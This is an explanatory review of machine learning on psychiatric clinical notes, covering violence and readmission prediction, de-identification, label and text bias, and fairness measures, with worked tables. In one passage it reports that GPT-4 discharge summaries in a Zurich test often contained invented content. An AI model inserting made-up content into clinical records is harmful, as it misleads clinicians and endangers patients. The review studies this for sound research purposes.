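# Machine learning on psychiatric clinical notes and how to audit it for bias by race, gender and other protected attributes

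## Psychiatric notes, the models trained on them and the question of bias

Psychiatric clinical notes are free-text entries in which psychiatrists and nurses describe what led to a patient's admission, how the patient talks and behaves, and which treatments staff have tried. Hospitals store them in electronic health records, and over roughly the past decade researchers have trained machine learning models on them to estimate, for example, whether a patient will become violent on the ward or return to hospital within a month. Such a model may make more mistakes for one group of patients than for another, or its output may change with a patient's gender, race or social position even when the illness is the same. A bias audit is a planned test of whether a model treats groups of patients differently and where any difference comes from.

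### What a psychiatric record contains

Part of any hospital record is structured data, meaning entries in fixed fields such as age, diagnosis code or drug dose. The rest is free text. Here is a fictional patient's admission in both forms. Its fields are like those that *Bias Discovery in Machine Learning Models for Mental Health* (Mosteiro, Kuiper and colleagues, 2022) uses from the psychiatry department of the University Medical Center Utrecht, in the Netherlands.

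| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Admission date | 12 March |
| Emergency admission | Yes |
| First admission | No |
| Gender | Man |
| Age at admission | 34 |
| Nursing ward | Acute and intensive care |
| Main diagnosis group | Schizophrenia and other psychotic disorders |
| Tranquillisers, first 24 hours | 10 mg (diazepam equivalent) |
| Violent incidents before admission | 0 |

And the note:

> Police brought in Mr A., 34, at 02:10 after neighbours heard shouting. Claims he has not slept for four nights. Talks fast, paces between the door and the nurses' office, irritable when asked to sit. His sister says by phone that he lost his warehouse job in the autumn and stopped his tablets soon after. She also interprets for their mother, with whom he lives. Asks whether he can go to church on Sunday. Refused medication, then took it an hour later from a nurse he knows from last year. Denies thoughts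 of suicide. Poor insight.

The fields show that a man with a psychotic disorder came in as an emergency, got a tranquilliser and has no violent incident on file. Only the note records that he was pacing, had lost his job and had stopped taking his tablets, and that he accepted medication from someone he knew. A nurse on the next shift would probably find that last detail the most useful. The note also contains things that nobody set out to record. The word "claims" casts some doubt on him, and "poor insight" is a judgement that another psychiatrist might not make. A reader can guess at his religion, his income and his family's first language, none of which has a field.

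Real notes are longer, and several people write them. *Fairness in AI-Based Mental Health* (Sogancioglu, Mosteiro and colleagues, 2024) reports that at Utrecht, psychiatrists write mainly about history and treatment, while nurses write about how patients are doing and what they did that day. Entries are typically 100 to 500 words long. The American emergency notes studied in *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (Valentine, Lepow and colleagues, 2026) have separate sections for the chief complaint, the history of the present illness, the mental status examination (appearance, speech, mood, thinking) and "collateral", which is what other people report about the patient, as the sister did in her phone call.

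Clinicians in other specialties can usually check an impression against a laboratory value or a scan, but psychiatrists have few such measurements. In their review, *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes*, Rao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that psychiatrists also use standardised rating scales inconsistently and infrequently, so even what could have been scored is often recorded only in prose. Vance, Way and colleagues (2025) point out in *Natural language processing to identify suicidal ideation and anhedonia* that structured scales do not regularly capture suicidal thoughts or anhedonia (the loss of pleasure), although both are symptoms of major depression. In *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?*, Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi (2019) note that psychiatry relies more heavily on notes for assessment and treatment than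 intensive care does, and that the subjectivity that makes psychiatric notes informative also makes them a likely source of bias.

### From a note to a flag

A text classifier turns a text into a score. Software first converts the words into numbers. A statistical model then combines the numbers into an estimate of risk, using weights fitted to past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. For Mr A., the estimate might be 0.31. The ward has to decide whether to act, so someone chooses a threshold, say 0.25, and the software flags every patient who scores above it.

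*Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment* (Menger, Spruit and colleagues, 2019) describes a model from the Utrecht department. The model uses the notes available by the end of a patient's first day to predict whether staff will report a violent incident, including verbal threats, in the rest of the first four weeks. The dataset had 3,189 admissions, with a median of about 2,100 words of notes for each.

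| | Violence reported | No violence reported |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised a flag | 97 | 188 |
| Model raised no flag | 193 | 2,711 |

The 97 are true positives and the 188 are false positives. The true positive rate, which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of admissions with violence that the model flagged (97 of 290, or 33%). The false positive rate is the share of admissions without violence that it flagged (188 of 2,899, or about 6.5%). Because admissions without violence outnumbered those with violence ten to one, even this low rate meant that about two flags in three were false. The flags were still informative, since violence followed in 34% of flagged admissions and in fewer than 7% of the others.

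Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 193 missed admissions but would also flag more patients who would not have hurt anyone. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Utrecht model reached 0.797, so given one admission that led to violence and one that did not, it scored the violent one higher about four times in five. A model with a good AUC can still produce a poor set of flags, and the flags are what affect patients on the ward.

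In a separate analysis of single terms, Menger and colleagues found that those most consistently associated with later violence at Utrecht included "aggressive" and "angry", but also "door", "walks" and "offered". These associations were all weak, with correlations no higher than 0.17. A model built on such text combines many weak cues, so it is hard to tell by inspection whether some of them are related to who the patient is.

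### What the models are for

Violence on the ward and readmission are both established prediction targets. Chen and colleagues predicted readmission within 30 days from the notes of 3,202 patients at a New England hospital. In *Predicting One-Year Psychiatric Rehospitalization Using Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning Methods*, Aydın, Karaca and colleagues (2026) used the discharge summaries of 622 patients in Türkiye.

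Evidence is mixed on how much text helps predict suicidal behaviour. *Clinical Note–Extracted Psychosocial Factors for Predicting Suicide Attempt Among ED Patients* (2026) followed 4,661 people discharged from emergency departments after reporting suicidal thoughts. Adding psychosocial factors from the notes significantly improved the prediction of later attempts, and chronic stress was the strongest predictor. Results were weaker in *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* (Levy, Levis and colleagues, 2026), which compared the notes of 4,584 US veterans who died by suicide with those of 22,657 who were alive on the same dates. Text alone gave an AUC of at most 0.644, and text with structured data gave 0.748. This is partly because the study matched each veteran who died with others whom the US Department of Veterans Affairs' existing risk program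 had placed at a similar level, so the notes could help only if they contained information that program had missed.

Many projects identify information already in the text, such as a diagnosis, a symptom or the age at which an illness began, rather than predict future events. This is harder than it sounds because the same fact can be written in different ways. *Two-Stage Extraction of Clinical Course Information From Psychiatric Discharge Summaries* (2026), which used language models for this task, gives the example of "First psychotic break at age 19" and "onset in 2009", which can be the same fact about the same person.

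Rao and colleagues found 101 studies on English-language psychiatric notes from 2021 to 2025, so their count excludes the Dutch work from Utrecht. Seventy relied on hand-written rules, alone or together with machine learning. Only six used large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, but those six include a new use, which is writing notes as well as reading them. In a test on 20 cases from a psychiatric hospital in Zurich, specialists compared discharge summaries drafted by GPT-4 with ones written by resident doctors. The review contradicts itself about the outcome. According to its text, the specialists preferred the AI summaries, but in its tabulated results the residents scored higher, 3.78 to 3.12, and 40% of the AI summaries contained invented content.

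All of this concerns text about a patient. A neighbouring field analyses what patients say or write, such as recorded interviews and social media posts. *In their own words* (2026), for example, presents case studies of what adolescents typed on their phones in the days before a suicide-related hospital admission. The difference matters for bias because an unusual phrase in a teenager's message is the teenager's own, whereas "irritable" in Mr A.'s note reflects his behaviour, the writer's reading of that behaviour and the ward's habits of description, and the model receives all three as a single word. What follows is about clinicians' notes.

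### What an error costs

Sogancioglu and colleagues interviewed psychiatrists and psychologists about violence prediction and asked them to assume that the ward would respond to a flag by restricting the patient's social activities or prescribing medication. Under that assumption, a false positive means that a patient who would have harmed nobody loses some freedom or takes a drug needlessly. A missed case can lead to an injured nurse or fellow patient. It can also harm the patient who was missed, because violence on a ward leads staff to use more restraint and seclusion (*Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations*, 2025).

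Which error does more harm depends on the outcome being predicted. For violence towards others, the clinicians worried most about false positives. For self-harm, Sogancioglu and colleagues argue that a false negative may do more damage, because a suicide attempt is worse than an unnecessary prescription. A patient at risk whom the model misses may get no extra care. Interpreting a gap between groups therefore requires knowing which error it concerns and what staff do when the model flags a patient.

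### Three things called bias

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age, disability or religion, that is legally or ethically suspect as a basis for unequal treatment. Writers on these models use "bias" for at least three relations between a protected attribute and a prediction, often without saying which one they mean.

One definition of bias is a difference in error rates between groups. Chen and colleagues use this definition and looked for such differences by race, gender and type of health insurance, which they used as a stand-in for income and social position. By this definition, a model that predicts violence is biased if, for example, it falsely flags men twice as often as women, whatever the cause.

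Another is dependence on the attribute itself. Mosteiro and colleagues want "equivalent outputs for equivalent patients" who differ only in something like gender or ethnicity. If Mr A. becomes Ms A. and every "he" becomes "she", with the rest of the note unchanged, the score should stay at 0.31. A serious objection to treating this as a general rule is that sex and age are clinically relevant to many psychiatric problems. The clinicians in the Utrecht interviews thought it unfair to withhold them where they are relevant. Removing the obvious words also may not remove the dependence, because the note is full of proxies, words that let a model infer a protected attribute without stating it.

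The last is prejudice in the record, which exists before anyone trains a model. Valentine and colleagues define clinician bias as a conscious or unconscious belief about a patient that is based on the patient's social or demographic characteristics and prevents impartial decisions. In the United States, Black patients receive schizophrenia diagnoses at two to four times the rate of White patients. To study this disparity, they used a language model to label the sentences in 29,005 patients' first emergency psychiatric notes as negative, neutral or positive. Patients whose notes had a higher share of negative sentences were more likely to have a schizophrenia diagnosis. After the analysis adjusted for that share, being Black was no longer significantly associated with the diagnosis, although Black men still had higher odds.

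Negative sentences may reflect prejudice, but they may also accurately describe someone who is very ill. The authors reply that severity is a less likely explanation because their language model declined to label some of the most explicit sentences, such as those about assault or self-harm. This defence seems weak, since they did not measure symptom severity and propose adding it in future work. The study shows that tone, race and diagnosis are entangled in these notes, but it does not establish how much of the tone is unfair.

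A model can be free of one of these biases and still have another. Suppose that staff file an incident report more readily when a Black patient raises his voice than when a White patient does. A model trained on those reports will learn to flag more Black patients, and its flags will be counted as correct when checked against those reports. Its error rates could be equal between the groups. If it uses only descriptions of behaviour, its scores could also stay the same when someone swaps the demographic words. Both tests can miss the bias because it is in the record, which they treat as accurate.

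### How the question reached text

Chen and colleagues compared error rates on psychiatric notes in 2019. Mosteiro and colleagues overlooked that work when they presented their 2022 paper as the first fairness evaluation of a model trained on real psychiatric data. Their Utrecht model used only structured fields to predict which patients would go on receiving benzodiazepines, a class of tranquillisers, and they found that gender influenced its predictions. They also observed that psychiatry keeps much of its data as unstructured text and that developers had started to build models on it. They wrote that it would be crucial to ensure that these models too were unbiased towards protected attributes as they came into clinical practice.

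Their own department already had such a model. Menger and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2022 paper, had compared its performance for early and late violence and for short and long admissions. They knew each patient's sex but did not compare its performance for men and women. Sogancioglu and colleagues published that comparison in 2024 for a later violence model trained on notes from the same department.

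## Turning psychiatric notes into training data

The dataset behind that comparison began as 834,834 Dutch notes that nurses and physicians in the Utrecht department wrote between August 2012 and March 2020. Before a model can train on such notes, someone has to decide which ones belong together, remove the names, attach an outcome to each case and convert the words into numbers. Mosteiro, Rijcken and colleagues (2020) describe how they did this in *Making sense of violence risk predictions using clinical notes*. Each step can introduce differences between groups of patients into the data, usually unintentionally.

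### Choosing the notes

Each case in the dataset is an admission period, the time a patient spends in one sub-department. The researchers joined all notes from 28 days before the start of a period to one day after the start into a single text. They labelled the period violent if the patient was involved in a violent incident between day 1 and day 28, and dropped periods with 100 or fewer words of text. That left 4,280 periods from 2,892 patients.

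For Mr A., who arrived on 12 March, the text would contain whatever staff wrote about him from mid-February to 13 March, and the label would depend on what happened from 13 March to 9 April. If he moves to the ward for psychotic disorders on 20 March and threatens a nurse on the 25th, the move starts a new period and the threat falls within the 28 days of both periods. He then appears in the dataset twice, labelled violent both times because of one incident. Patients who frequently change wards therefore count for more than patients who stay on one ward. Mosteiro and colleagues kept all of a patient's periods on the same side of the split between training and test data, since a model could otherwise score well by using details specific to patients in the training data.

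The text stops after one day so that notes about an incident cannot help to "predict" it. As a result, violence in the first 24 hours does not count as an outcome, even if the notes describe it. Length of stay also affects the labels. In the earlier Utrecht data of Menger and colleagues, half of all admissions lasted 16 days or less. A patient who goes home on day 10 without a violent incident gets the same label as one who spent four weeks on the ward without one, despite having had less time to be violent there. If one group of patients tends to stay longer, some of its extra violence will be due to the extra time on the ward.

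The amount of text also differs between patients. Someone the hospital already knew in February has four weeks of earlier notes, while a new patient has one day's worth. Perets, Stagno and colleagues (2024), in *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, describe "informative presence bias", which arises when sicker people have more data on file than healthier ones. Their review left out psychiatry, but the Utrecht notes fit the pattern. Texts about patients who became violent were longer on average, and word count was one of the features the researchers' models relied on most often. So anything that changes how much staff write about a group, such as a language barrier that cuts an interview short, could also change that group's scores.

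### Removing names and cleaning the text

De-identification means removing information that could reveal who a patient is. In the United States, hospitals that share records under the "Safe Harbor" rule of the federal health privacy law must remove 18 types of identifying information. The Utrecht researchers used DEDUCE, a program that de-identifies Dutch medical text.

This protects privacy, but it hides little about the groups a patient belongs to. The software should mask Mr A.'s name in his note, but it would leave "Mr", "his sister", the warehouse job, the church and the mother who needs an interpreter. Sogancioglu and colleagues found gender pronouns throughout the de-identified Utrecht notes. In *Identifying Psychosis Episodes in Psychiatric Admission Notes* (2024), Hua, Blackley and colleagues used notes from McLean Hospital, a psychiatric hospital in Massachusetts. They masked addresses,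 dates, the names of doctors and hospitals, patient identifiers and long numbers, but nothing on their list concerned sex, race or religion.

De-identification software also misses some people's names more often than other people's. For *In the Name of Fairness* (2023), Xiao, Lim and colleagues turned 100 discharge records from a Massachusetts hospital group into templates with gaps where the names had been. They then filled the gaps from 16 sets of names that differed in gender, race, how common the names were and the decade in which they were popular. Filling each template ten times from each set produced 16,000 notes with 116,160 mentions of names. Because every set went into the same templates, differences between sets in how many names a tool found must come from the names or from how they fitted the surrounding text.

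The researchers tested nine tools. Recall, the share of mentions that a tool found, ranged from 62.9% for spaCy to 97.4% for flair, both general-purpose language libraries. Eight tools had statistically significant differences in recall by race. The gap was widest for NeuroNER, a tool trained on clinical records. It found 94.4% of all mentions but did badly on Asian names, and its recall for the racial group furthest from the average differed from that average by 8.9 percentage points. Averaged over the nine tools, recall was higher for the rarest White names than for more common Asian ones. Differences by gender were much smaller.

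Some names are missed partly because they are also words or places. "An" and "Cleveland" were among the hardest first names to find. But the racial differences persisted when Xiao and colleagues compared only ambiguous names. Further training on clinical text filled with names from all 16 sets reduced NeuroNER's average racial gap from 4.4 to 1.9 points, whereas training with only the most popular names widened it to 6.5. GPT-4, given a two-sentence instruction and no further training, found 98.0% of name mentions, with a racial gap of 0.1 points.

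The test notes had about seven mentions of names each, so even Amazon's tool, with 92.5% recall, would leave about one name in every two notes. A surname left in the text endangers the patient's privacy and gives a model a clue to ethnicity. Xiao and colleagues used American names in general hospital records and did not test DEDUCE, so we cannot estimate from their figures how large the problem is at Utrecht.

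Ordinary text cleaning can matter as much for gender. Mosteiro and colleagues converted the text to lower case, removed accents and punctuation, reduced words to their stems and deleted stop words (frequent words such as "the" and "of"). Stop-word lists generally include pronouns and negations, so deleting these words may remove many signs of a patient's gender, along with the "not" in "not aggressive". Sogancioglu and colleagues instead removed digits, symbols and single characters from the Utrecht notes and kept the pronouns.

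Deleting pronouns would still have left gendered titles in the notes. At the second hospital Menger and colleagues studied, in the Rotterdam area, the 20 terms most consistently associated with violence included "Dhr wilde", which means "Mr wanted".

### What the label records

The number of violent periods differs by gender. Sogancioglu and colleagues give the counts, from which the base rates follow.

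| | Admission periods | Labelled violent | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2,081 | 259 | 12.4% |
| Women | 2,199 | 166 | 7.5% |
| All | 4,280 | 425 | 9.9% |

A man's period was 1.65 times as likely as a woman's to have a violent label. The label comes from a form, so this ratio reflects reported incidents and may not match the difference in actual violence. Menger and colleagues explain that staff must report every violent incident, and that those involved describe it and score its severity. Their definition covered threats and violence towards others, whether verbal or physical. It excluded self-harm, sexual intimidation and vandalism, and it ignored severity, so a shouted threat counts as much as a punch.

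A label exists only if the patient does something, a member of staff regards it as threatening, and somebody fills in the form. Staff have to use far more judgement in classifying a raised voice than a blow that injures a nurse, and a patient's sex may sway that judgement, just as race may. Menger and colleagues acknowledge that reporting differs between wards and that they cannot quantify this.

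If men and women were equally violent, staff would have to report violent periods among women only about 60% as often as among men to produce these figures (7.5 divided by 12.4). That would be a very large difference in reporting, so at least some of the gap is probably real. A smaller difference in reporting could still explain part of it, but the dataset doesn't show how much. Perets and colleagues point out that a difference in prevalence between groups does not by itself prove bias. It also doesn't rule bias out. Sogancioglu and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the labels as the truth, and every error rate computed on this dataset depends on the same assumption.

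Labels for other outcomes also have gaps. Aydın and colleagues counted a readmission only if the patient came back to the same hospital, so a patient who moved to another city and relapsed there would count as a success. Anonymisation had also reduced admission dates to quarters of the year, so they could not tell whether 12 of the patients who returned had done so within a year, and they excluded those patients.

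When experts label the notes, the labels no longer depend on incident forms, but they still depend on what the clinician wrote. To find patients with psychosis, Hua and colleagues used software to extract the phrases around words such as "hallucinations", "paranoid", "bizarre" and "odd", and two psychiatrists judged each patient from those phrases. A check against 470 full records gave a positive predictive value of 97%, so the psychiatrists reliably judged what was in the record. But if an admitting clinician had described a Black patient's ordinary mistrust of hospitals as "paranoid", the psychiatrists would have had little reason to doubt it. Black patients made up 11.5% of the psychosis group and 6.9% of the others, and no one can tell from the labels how much of that difference began with the admission notes.

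*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) used a newer method that needs no annotators. It used intensive-care patients' later notes to label the outcomes to be predicted from their earlier notes. In psychiatry, clinicians' notes would then supply both the evidence and the outcome, so if clinicians habitually described some patients as hostile, their later notes could appear to confirm their earlier ones.

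### Turning words into numbers

The simplest way to represent a text is to count its words. Mr A.'s text becomes a long row of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, and most of them are zero. TF-IDF, short for term frequency-inverse document frequency, adjusts the counts for how common each word is. In its basic form:

weight = (occurrences in this text) × log(number of texts ÷ number of texts with the word)

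If "medication" occurs in 4,000 of the 4,280 Utrecht texts and "warehouse" in only 20, three mentions of "medication" get a weight of about 0.2, while a single mention of "warehouse" gets 5.4. This helps to pick out what is distinctive about a patient, but a patient's job, faith or language is often distinctive too.

Topic models group words that tend to occur in the same texts. The usual method, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with probabilities. The researcher sets the number of topics, and the software estimates the topics and reduces each text to a short list of topic proportions.

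In *Predicting early psychiatric readmission with natural language processing of narrative discharge summaries*, Rumshisky, Ghassemi and colleagues (2016) gave an early demonstration of how much text from notes could improve prediction. They studied 4,687 patients admitted to Massachusetts General Hospital for major depression between 1994 and 2012, of whom 470 were readmitted with a psychiatric diagnosis within 30 days. A model using only age, gender, public insurance and a score for physical illness had an AUC of 0.618. Adding up to 1,000 of the most informative words from each patient's notes raised it to 0.682, and adding 75 topics instead raised it to 0.784. At the default threshold, the topic model flagged 75% of the patients who were readmitted and 37% of those who were not. Since only one patient in ten was readmitted, fewer than one in five flagged patients would be readmitted.

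Several of the topics concerned symptoms, such as anxiety or suicide, and another concerned the period after childbirth. That last topic provides good evidence of some patients' sex even if a developer deletes the gender field, but deleting the topic would also remove clinically relevant information.

An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word or a text. Software learns it from how people use words together, so "angry" and "irritated" end up with similar lists. Menger and colleagues reached their AUC of 0.797 with a method now usually called Doc2Vec, which learns one list for a whole text. On the larger Utrecht dataset, Mosteiro and colleagues compared Doc2Vec with 25 LDA topics and found an AUC of 0.78 to 0.79 with either method. They preferred a stricter measure for rare outcomes, the area under the precision-recall curve, which ignores the many patients for whom a model correctly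 predicts that the outcome won't occur. It was about 0.3, compared with 0.10 for guessing.

The choice of text representation can make a bigger difference than that. The meta-analysis *Predicting criminal and violent outcomes in psychiatry* reports a study of 2,521 psychiatric admissions in which the same type of model had AUCs ranging from 0.654 with embeddings of single words to 0.788 with embeddings of whole documents.

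Sogancioglu and colleagues used a simpler method. They learned a list of 100 numbers for each word and averaged the lists over each text. Averaging discards word order, so a note that Mr A. "refused medication, then took it" has the same average as a note that he "took medication, then refused it". It also spreads information about gender across all 100 numbers, because every "he" shifts the average slightly. A developer therefore has no single "gender" column to delete.

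Transformers, the type of model behind BERT and today's chatbots, compute a word's representation from the words around it. Developers usually start with a pretrained language model, one already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tune it by training it further on labelled notes. BERT-type models generally accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The median text in Menger and colleagues' Utrecht data had about 2,100 words, so less than a quarter of it would fit.

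The developer has to choose which text to cut. Keeping the beginning might preserve an old referral letter and lose last night's nursing note. Hua and colleagues kept the parts of each note that contained keywords for psychosis. Their fine-tuned transformer then reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and sensitivity, with a maximum of 1) of 0.884. A conventional classifier using TF-IDF did just as well, at 0.888, while the hospital's diagnosis codes scored 0.761. The models' scores may be somewhat inflated, because the psychiatrists based their labels on phrases that had also been selected by keyword.

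Large language models do not need to be trained on the notes. A user can give the model a whole note and an instruction, such as "list the diagnoses". This removes most of the length problem, and labelled examples are needed only for testing. But the hospital has no control over which texts the model learned from.

### A model from another hospital

Menger and colleagues swapped models between two hospitals, which few developers of such models had tried. The Rotterdam hospital's own model had an AUC of 0.764, close to Utrecht's. When they used the Utrecht model in Rotterdam, the AUC fell to 0.643, and the model identified 33 of 247 violent admissions, compared with 83 for the local model. The loss was smaller when they used the Rotterdam model in Utrecht, where the AUC fell from 0.797 to 0.722.

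Patients in Rotterdam were twelve years older on average than those in Utrecht, more of them were men (64% compared with 48%), and more had substance-related diagnoses. The writing also differed, with "door" and "colleague" associated with violence in Utrecht and "office" and "staff" the corresponding terms in Rotterdam. The swap cannot separate these explanations, but the results make it risky to buy a finished model and assume that its published accuracy will hold. An audit from the original hospital probably won't hold either, for the same reasons.

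### What recent models achieve

Results from 2026 on real psychiatric text are good for some tasks and poor for others. Ortega, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, assigned 85 diagnosis codes to 79,048 short diagnostic entries in Spanish, rather than to full notes. A fine-tuned transformer had the best F1 score, 0.866, when every code assignment counted equally. Plain word counts and TF-IDF scored about 0.84, while Doc2Vec and LDA did worst.

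The researchers say the transformer picked up implicit cues, but its small margin over word counts suggests that most of its performance came from keywords. Some descriptions even contained an abbreviated diagnosis code, which the researchers expanded into its full name before training. Rare diagnoses remained a problem, and the best model never correctly assigned four of the codes, one of which had 55 examples. If a rare diagnosis is concentrated in one group of patients, most of these errors will affect that group, even if the overall score is high.

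Predicting future outcomes is harder. Aydın and colleagues' best model for predicting readmission within a year had an AUC of only 0.602. It used structured data and 12 themes, such as manic symptoms and unemployment, that software had found with keywords. Embeddings from a Turkish version of BERT gave 0.550, not far above guessing. This is weak evidence against transformers in general, because the dataset had only 106 readmissions, too few for the researchers to fine-tune the model. Levy and colleagues did not do much better at predicting suicide from text alone, with an AUC of 0.644 on a far larger dataset.

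General-purpose language models show a similar pattern. *MentalSeek-Dx* (2026) tested 18 of them on 712 real psychiatric records that psychiatrists had labelled using a set of 76 disorders. The models were good at naming the broad category but systematically failed to name the specific disorder. In the intensive-care study, further training on notes helped, and the adapted model slightly outperformed GPT-5.

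Useful predictions can also be made without notes. In *Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events* (2026), Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues used structured data alone to predict ward incidents in Ontario over the next 24 hours, with an AUC of 0.83. That's a different task from predicting four weeks ahead, so the result doesn't show that structured data beat notes. But it gives hospitals a reason to check what notes add before accepting the extra risk of bias they bring.

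### Four places where bias enters

*Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019) traces biased predictions to four points in building a model. A remedy for bias that arises at one point often does nothing for bias that arises at another.

Selection bias arises when the people in the training data differ from the people the model will be used on. Shah and colleagues give the example of grammar software that was trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and works best on the language of the middle-aged White men who wrote most of the articles. In the Utrecht dataset, the choice of wards, the 28-day window and the 100-word minimum can each introduce selection bias. It is also one explanation for the loss of accuracy in Rotterdam.

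Label bias occurs when errors in the recorded outcomes depend on the protected attribute. At Utrecht, it enters through the incident form. Collecting more notes would not help, since the new labels would come from the same form.

Shah and colleagues use "semantic bias" to mean bias in the representation. Embeddings learned from ordinary text may, for example, place "doctor" closer to "he" than to "she", and a model built on them inherits the association. Psychiatric notes add a problem that their scheme doesn't clearly cover. Many of their examples concern people's own writing, but it was a clinician who wrote that Mr A. "claims" not to have slept. Such slanted wording is in the text before anyone computes an embedding, so "text bias" seems a better term for both problems.

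Overamplification happens during training, when a model exaggerates a difference present in the data. In one collection of captioned images, 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen mentioned a woman, and standard models trained on it predicted a woman 63% of the time. In an extreme case using the Utrecht base rates, a model that could detect only gender would give every man a risk of 12.4% and every woman 7.5%. With a threshold of 10%, it would flag all the men and none of the women.

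A real model has much more information, but the one that Sogancioglu and colleagues trained still falsely flagged men more than twice as often as women, a higher ratio than the 1.65 in the labels. This is a reason for suspicion but not proof, because false positive rates and base rates are different quantities. A direct test would compare the percentages of men and women the model flags with the percentages in the labels, 12.4% and 7.5%.

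## Auditing a model built on structured data, and what that audit cannot see in text

Group measures are calculations that start from the percentage of each group that a model flags. They require only each patient's group, recorded outcome and prediction. Most fairness research has applied them to structured data, as did two psychiatric studies, one on tranquillisers in Utrecht and one on aggression in Toronto. The same measures work for a model trained on notes, but the source of a difference between groups is much harder to find.

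### Five measures on one small table

Suppose a model predicts violence for 100 men and 100 women on an invented ward.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Violent, flagged | 12 | 8 |
| Violent, not flagged | 8 | 2 |
| Not violent, flagged | 16 | 9 |
| Not violent, not flagged | 64 | 81 |

The model flagged 28 men and 17 women. Its true positive rate (TPR) was 60% for men (12 of 20) and 80% for women (8 of 10). Its false positive rate (FPR) was 20% for men (16 of 80) and 10% for women (9 of 90). With F for the share of a group that the model flags, and men as the reference group, the measures are:

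| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | F(women) − F(men) | 0.17 − 0.28 = −0.11 |
| Disparate impact | F(women) ÷ F(men) | 0.17 ÷ 0.28 = 0.61 |
| Equal opportunity difference | TPR(women) − TPR(men) | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 |
| False positive rate difference | FPR(women) − FPR(men) | 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 |
| Average odds difference | ½ × (FPR difference + TPR difference) | ½ × (−0.10 + 0.20) = 0.05 |

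A difference of 0 or a ratio of 1 means that the groups are equal on that measure.

Statistical parity and disparate impact do not depend on which patients were actually violent. A perfect model would flag only the 20 violent men and the 10 violent women, and its disparate impact would be 0.5, worse than the flawed model's 0.61. These measures therefore make sense as tests of fairness only if there is reason to think that the groups should have equal rates or that the recorded rates are wrong.

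Equal opportunity compares groups among patients who became violent, while predictive equality compares them among patients who did not. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) defines predictive equality for pretrial detention as detaining equal shares of each race among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime if released. On the ward, this means equal false positive rates across groups. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends equal opportunity where a positive prediction brings a benefit, such as a job, and predictive equality where it brings a burden. Predictive equality therefore fits the Utrecht clinicians' worry about false alarms for violence. But it ignores missed cases, so a model could satisfy it while missing every woman who became violent.

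The average odds difference can mislead because gaps in opposite directions cancel. Here it is only 0.05, although the model misses a larger share of violent men than of violent women and falsely flags a larger share of nonviolent men than of nonviolent women. The documentation of AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit, also defines a version that averages the absolute values of the two gaps. On this table, that version gives 0.15.

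The signs also depend on which label is treated as favourable. In the toolkit introduced in *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), the user declares one group "privileged" and one label "favourable", meaning that it brings the person an advantage, such as getting a loan or not being arrested. The toolkit then treats the favourable label as the positive one in every formula. Being flagged for violence is not an advantage, so on the invented ward the favourable label would be "no flag". Disparate impact then becomes 0.83 ÷ 0.72 = 1.15. The equal opportunity difference becomes 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, because it now compares the shares of harmless patients whom the model does not flag. The toolkit reports this as equal opportunity, but in the terms used above it is predictive equality. Readers therefore need to know which label was declared favourable to interpret a published "equal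 opportunity difference".

### Benzodiazepines in Utrecht

In 2022, Mosteiro and colleagues used AIF360 on their model of continued benzodiazepine use. These drugs are addictive in high doses, and the model could help staff find patients at risk of taking them for too long. They expected the model to use gender unfairly, because clinically, gender should not affect who gets the drugs.

The data covered 3,192 completed admissions of at least 14 days between 2011 and 2021 (1,724 of men and 1,468 of women). On day 14, the model predicted whether staff would give the patient any benzodiazepine during the rest of the stay. Staff did so in 1,980 admissions (62%). All the inputs came from fixed fields like those in Mr A.'s record. The researchers trained a logistic regression, which multiplies each field by a weight and adds up the results, and a random forest, which combines the predictions of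 500 decision trees. They tested both on patients outside the training data, in five rounds, and averaged the results.

They then tried two corrections. Reweighing changes how much each training case counts. The "prejudice remover" adds a penalty during training when predictions depend on gender.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Disparate impact | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | Average odds difference |
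|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.834 | 0.793 | −0.110 | −0.038 | −0.046 |
| with reweighing | 0.830 | 0.869 | −0.066 | 0.004 | −0.003 |
| with prejudice remover | 0.793 | 0.886 | −0.060 | −0.020 | −0.008 |
| Random forest | 0.843 | 0.796 | −0.083 | −0.013 | −0.018 |
| with reweighing | 0.847 | 0.830 | −0.070 | 0.001 | −0.004 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, so guessing gives 0.5. With men as the privileged group, a disparate impact of 0.793 means women got the favourable prediction 79% as often as men.

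The paper does not make clear which prediction that was. It gives the favourable class as "man", which is a group and not a prediction. The logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.843. If "no drug" had been the positive class, a model with this balanced accuracy could not have had an F1 score above about 0.80, so the researchers must have scored performance with "drug given" as positive. They probably used the same label for the fairness measures, but AIF360 lets users set the favourable label for those separately.

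The figure of 0.793 is compatible with opposite results for women, depending on which outcome was treated as favourable. If it was "drug given", the model predicted continued use less often for women, and a hospital that used the predictions to offer help with stopping would offer it to fewer women. If it was "no drug", the model predicted continued use more often for women, and they would get more of the help.

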